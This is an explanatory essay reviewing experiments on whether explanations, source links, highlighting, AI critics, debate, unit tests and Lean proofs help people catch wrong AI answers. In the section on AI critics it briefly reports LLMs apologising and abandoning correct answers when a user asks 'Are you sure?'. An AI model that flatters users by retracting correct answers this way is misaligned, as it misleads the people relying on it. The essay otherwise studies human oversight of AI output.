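Many AI systems give reasons for their answers, and researchers hoped that bad reasons would help people notice bad answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

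The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when shown the AI's confidence alone and 88% when also shown an explanation of its answer. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious and participants had learned to discount its advice.

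For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. If someone can write equally plausible arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, an argument's plausibility has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Readers who find such arguments convincing will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

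An explanation can help more if it makes the AI's errors easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

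In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which took much longer to solve, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped less, because people had to trace the route themselves. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. In another of the five studies, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. These results fit the inequality well, since the drawn path lowers C and the bonus raises L.

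Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a path drawn through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate, which makes an answer quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but a reader can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. The help can be one-sided, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

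Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether people given AI advice with an explanation did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without the explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification themselves, when the results were already public.

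### Explanations written by language models

An LLM's argument can be harder to check than a path through a maze, because a wrong path has to cross a wall, while an argument for a false claim can read smoothly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Every question came with an LLM's answer, which was right half the time. The LLM's answer was shown with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table shows the average over right and wrong AI answers.

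| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. On such questions, even the best combination left people little more accurate than a coin toss.

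Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent give a share of about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The difference may partly reflect the particular questions, but contradictions do seem to help some readers reject wrong answers.

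*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on LSAT questions. People were right 72.5% of the time with explanations from an LLM, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its prediction. The model alone was right 60% of the time, so people were not simply copying it. The reported statistics suggest that only 80 to 90 people took part, but the differences between the groups were too large to be explained by chance.

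LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to check an argument, so a good explanation can direct attention to the step that matters. That can't be the whole reason for the success, because expert explanations raised accuracy only to 55.5% in the same study, and Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit on the same kind of question. The quality and detail of the explanation may also matter.

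The layout of an LLM's reasoning may affect how easily people find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people an LLM's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. People found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but 57.1% of the time in a format that stated a plan and then carried it out. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct texts in the planned format, compared with 7.7% in the plain one.

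Slightly more people preferred the planned format (13 against 11), so asking users which layout they liked would not have revealed the problem. The false alarm rates are less certain than they look because the percentages correspond to only five and two mistakes in 26 judgements. The gap in finding real errors is larger and harder to dismiss.

These results are consistent with Levy and colleagues' finding that readers can't tell which sentences of a model's reasoning caused later ones. A reader can check that 3 × 60 is 180 without knowing what led the model to write it. Written reasoning can therefore help people check an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached it.

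### Links to sources

A link lets readers compare a claim with a source outside the chatbot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers had checked the sources and found that all were real and relevant, and that their information tended to be accurate.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because those who clicked were more careful or knew more.

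*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found that people rarely check references. On every chatbot tested, they hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and people hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Users were satisfied with the answers, even those from chatbots with less accurate references.

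In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who received citations checked at least one. People who checked more trusted the answers less. They may have found faults in the citations, or checked because they were already suspicious. After people checked randomly chosen citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

Links can make an answer look better supported even when nobody opens them. Several participants in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that the mere presence of sources made the AI more credible. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent more time on their first search task when its answer came with references, but found no evidence that they noticed when some of the references were invalid.

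A working link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Before relying on a citation, a reader has to find the relevant passage, check whether it supports the claim, and judge whether the source is trustworthy. Lateral reading helps with that last step. A chatbot that quotes the exact passage beside each claim makes the comparison much easier, as long as software confirms that the quotation appears in the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that presentation affects whether people verify sources, but that the best design is still unclear.

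### Highlighting doubtful parts

An interface can also highlight the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. LLMs assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that they might write next, and software can colour the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes mixed results. In one study, such highlights more than doubled the accuracy of people using an LLM to research cars, especially when the LLM had made a mistake. In another, they brought no significant benefit to people completing computer programs with AI suggestions. When the highlights instead marked the code that programmers would probably need to edit, people finished faster, made more targeted changes and wrote programs that passed more tests.

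A token's probability is an imperfect guide to whether a statement is true. A model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would have worked equally well, and it may give a high probability to a false claim that many people repeat. A tool that highlights low-probability tokens will then mark the harmless word and miss the false claim.

Readers may also assume that unmarked answers are correct. In the traveller's example, the marks were quite good, but of every 100 answers, 75 were unmarked and five of those were wrong. If each of those errors would cost her $200 instead of $20, she should check the unmarked answers too.

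### A second AI as critic

Finding a flaw is often harder than confirming one that someone else has pointed out. An AI critic, which looks for errors in its own or another system's output, may therefore reduce the work people have to do. Passi and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries. A reader can check a critic's objection against the original text, much as people could check the path drawn through the maze.

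A critic may also supply a missing fact. In a study by Goyal and colleagues that the review describes, background information reduced acceptance of wrong AI answers from 61% to 47%. For example, if a chatbot names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, a note that he was American exposes the mistake. But background information also made people more confident when the information itself was wrong.

Another approach is to present arguments on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not easily solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups of 25 saw the answers in a different form.

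| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw nothing. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall in the share accepted, from 54% to 47% with the two-sided format, could also be due to chance.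 The format looks promising, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

In a fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, cited by Passi and colleagues, two-sided explanations improved accuracy by about 20% where a one-sided explanation was wrong. However, people also found explanations with contradictions or made-up facts convincing, and became less accurate as a result. A critic can mislead people in the same way by inventing a flaw or approving a false answer.

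Asking a chatbot to check its own answer carries the first of these risks. Passi and colleagues note that LLMs often apologise and change a correct answer when a user challenges it. For example, a model that has correctly located the Taj Mahal might say it is in Australia when the user asks "Are you sure?" A retraction is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. Balani and Panda's harsh reviewer similarly cast doubt on a real effect.

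### Debate and shared errors

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the judge doesn't have to find them unaided. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

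Two features of the experiment made the judges' task easier. Software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so judges didn't have to wonder whether a debater had made them up. Also, one debater always argued for the right answer. Outside an experiment, nobody can arrange that without already knowing the answer, and if both systems make the same mistake, there may be no debater arguing for the right answer.

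The same problem limits critics. Suppose 20 of 100 AI answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It objects to 14 wrong answers and eight right ones, which leaves six errors among 78 unchallenged answers, or 8%. If the critic instead shares the first system's mistake in half of the wrong cases and never objects to those, it catches seven of the other ten errors. That leaves 13 errors among 85 unchallenged answers, or 15%. A reader who assumes that the two systems make independent mistakes will therefore estimate an error rate about half the true one.

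Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but it doesn't remove it. In tests by Marcoccia and colleagues, three leading models from three different companies couldn't name Monica's vehicle. A critic built on any of them could not have supplied the right answer, although it might have flagged that it lacked the answer. Watching the film is a better way to check such an answer than adding another model.

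### Software tests

People can check some answers without relying on anyone's opinion. If an AI system writes a program, for example, a person can run it. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

Suppose an AI writes a function to identify leap years, and it only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right result for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so tests on those years will pass. But years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

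The faulty function gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. A hundred tests on randomly chosen years would all pass about 47% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take about 400 tests. A programmer who knows the rule needs only one test, on 1900. As in Wason's number task, tests are most useful when chosen to expose a likely mistake.

Someone has to know the correct result for each test of AI-written code. If the AI writes both a date function and its tests, a test may wrongly expect 1900 to be a leap year, and a function with the same error will pass. A person can reduce this risk by writing the most important tests before seeing the code, or at least by checking the expected results. This is often much less work than reading the whole program, but passing tests don't show that the code handles untested inputs correctly.

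### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can do. But a long proof is hard to check, and one false step can invalidate it. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. An author writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring an unlikely fault in the kernel. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and regardless of how persuasive it sounds. Authors can add their own axioms or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean warns about gaps and can list every axiom a proof uses, a list that readers should check.

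Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which has no known proof, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system writes "some even number" instead of "every even number". Lean will accept a one-line proof of that statement, because 4 is 2 + 2, but the proof doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

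Definitions can cause subtler mistakes. Lean's standard library gives 1 ÷ 0 the value 0, and in the natural numbers it also gives 3 − 5 the value 0. These conventions are convenient, and harmless to someone who knows them, but a familiar-looking formula may mean something different in Lean. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the original.

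This comparison usually takes far less work than checking the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them with formal proofs. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript by hand would take about 14 years to check them all. If a manuscript's main result has a complete Lean proof, the specialist can concentrate on the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms. If the formal proof covers only a lemma, a smaller result used along the way, the specialist still has to check the rest of the argument.

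The manuscripts without formal proofs need the full check. The success of the others is only limited evidence that these are correct, because the results that are easiest to formalise may also be the ones an AI system is most likely to get right. A formal proof also does not show that a result is new or important.

### Comparing the tools

The most reliable tools apply to the fewest questions. Lean can't check a medical recommendation, and a unit test can't check what happened in a film. For most questions people ask a chatbot, they can choose from explanations, sources, highlights and critics, but they still have to make the final judgement themselves.

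| Tool | What it can catch | What it can miss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation or written reasoning | Contradictions and faulty steps | False claims that fit together well | Many experiments with mixed results; better when people can verify the answer |
| Links to sources | Claims that a reliable source contradicts | Everything, if nobody opens the link; errors in the source | One good experiment shows a modest benefit; several studies find that people seldom check |
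| Highlighting | Errors in the marked parts | Errors the model made with high probability | A few studies, with results that depend on the task |
| AI critic or debate | Flaws that a person can confirm once they are pointed out | Errors that both systems share | Encouraging experiments, but little evidence about shared errors in everyday use |
| Unit tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Untested inputs; wrong expected results | Conclusive for the tested inputs if the expected results are right |
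| Lean proof | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't say what the author meant | Close to certain for the formal statement |
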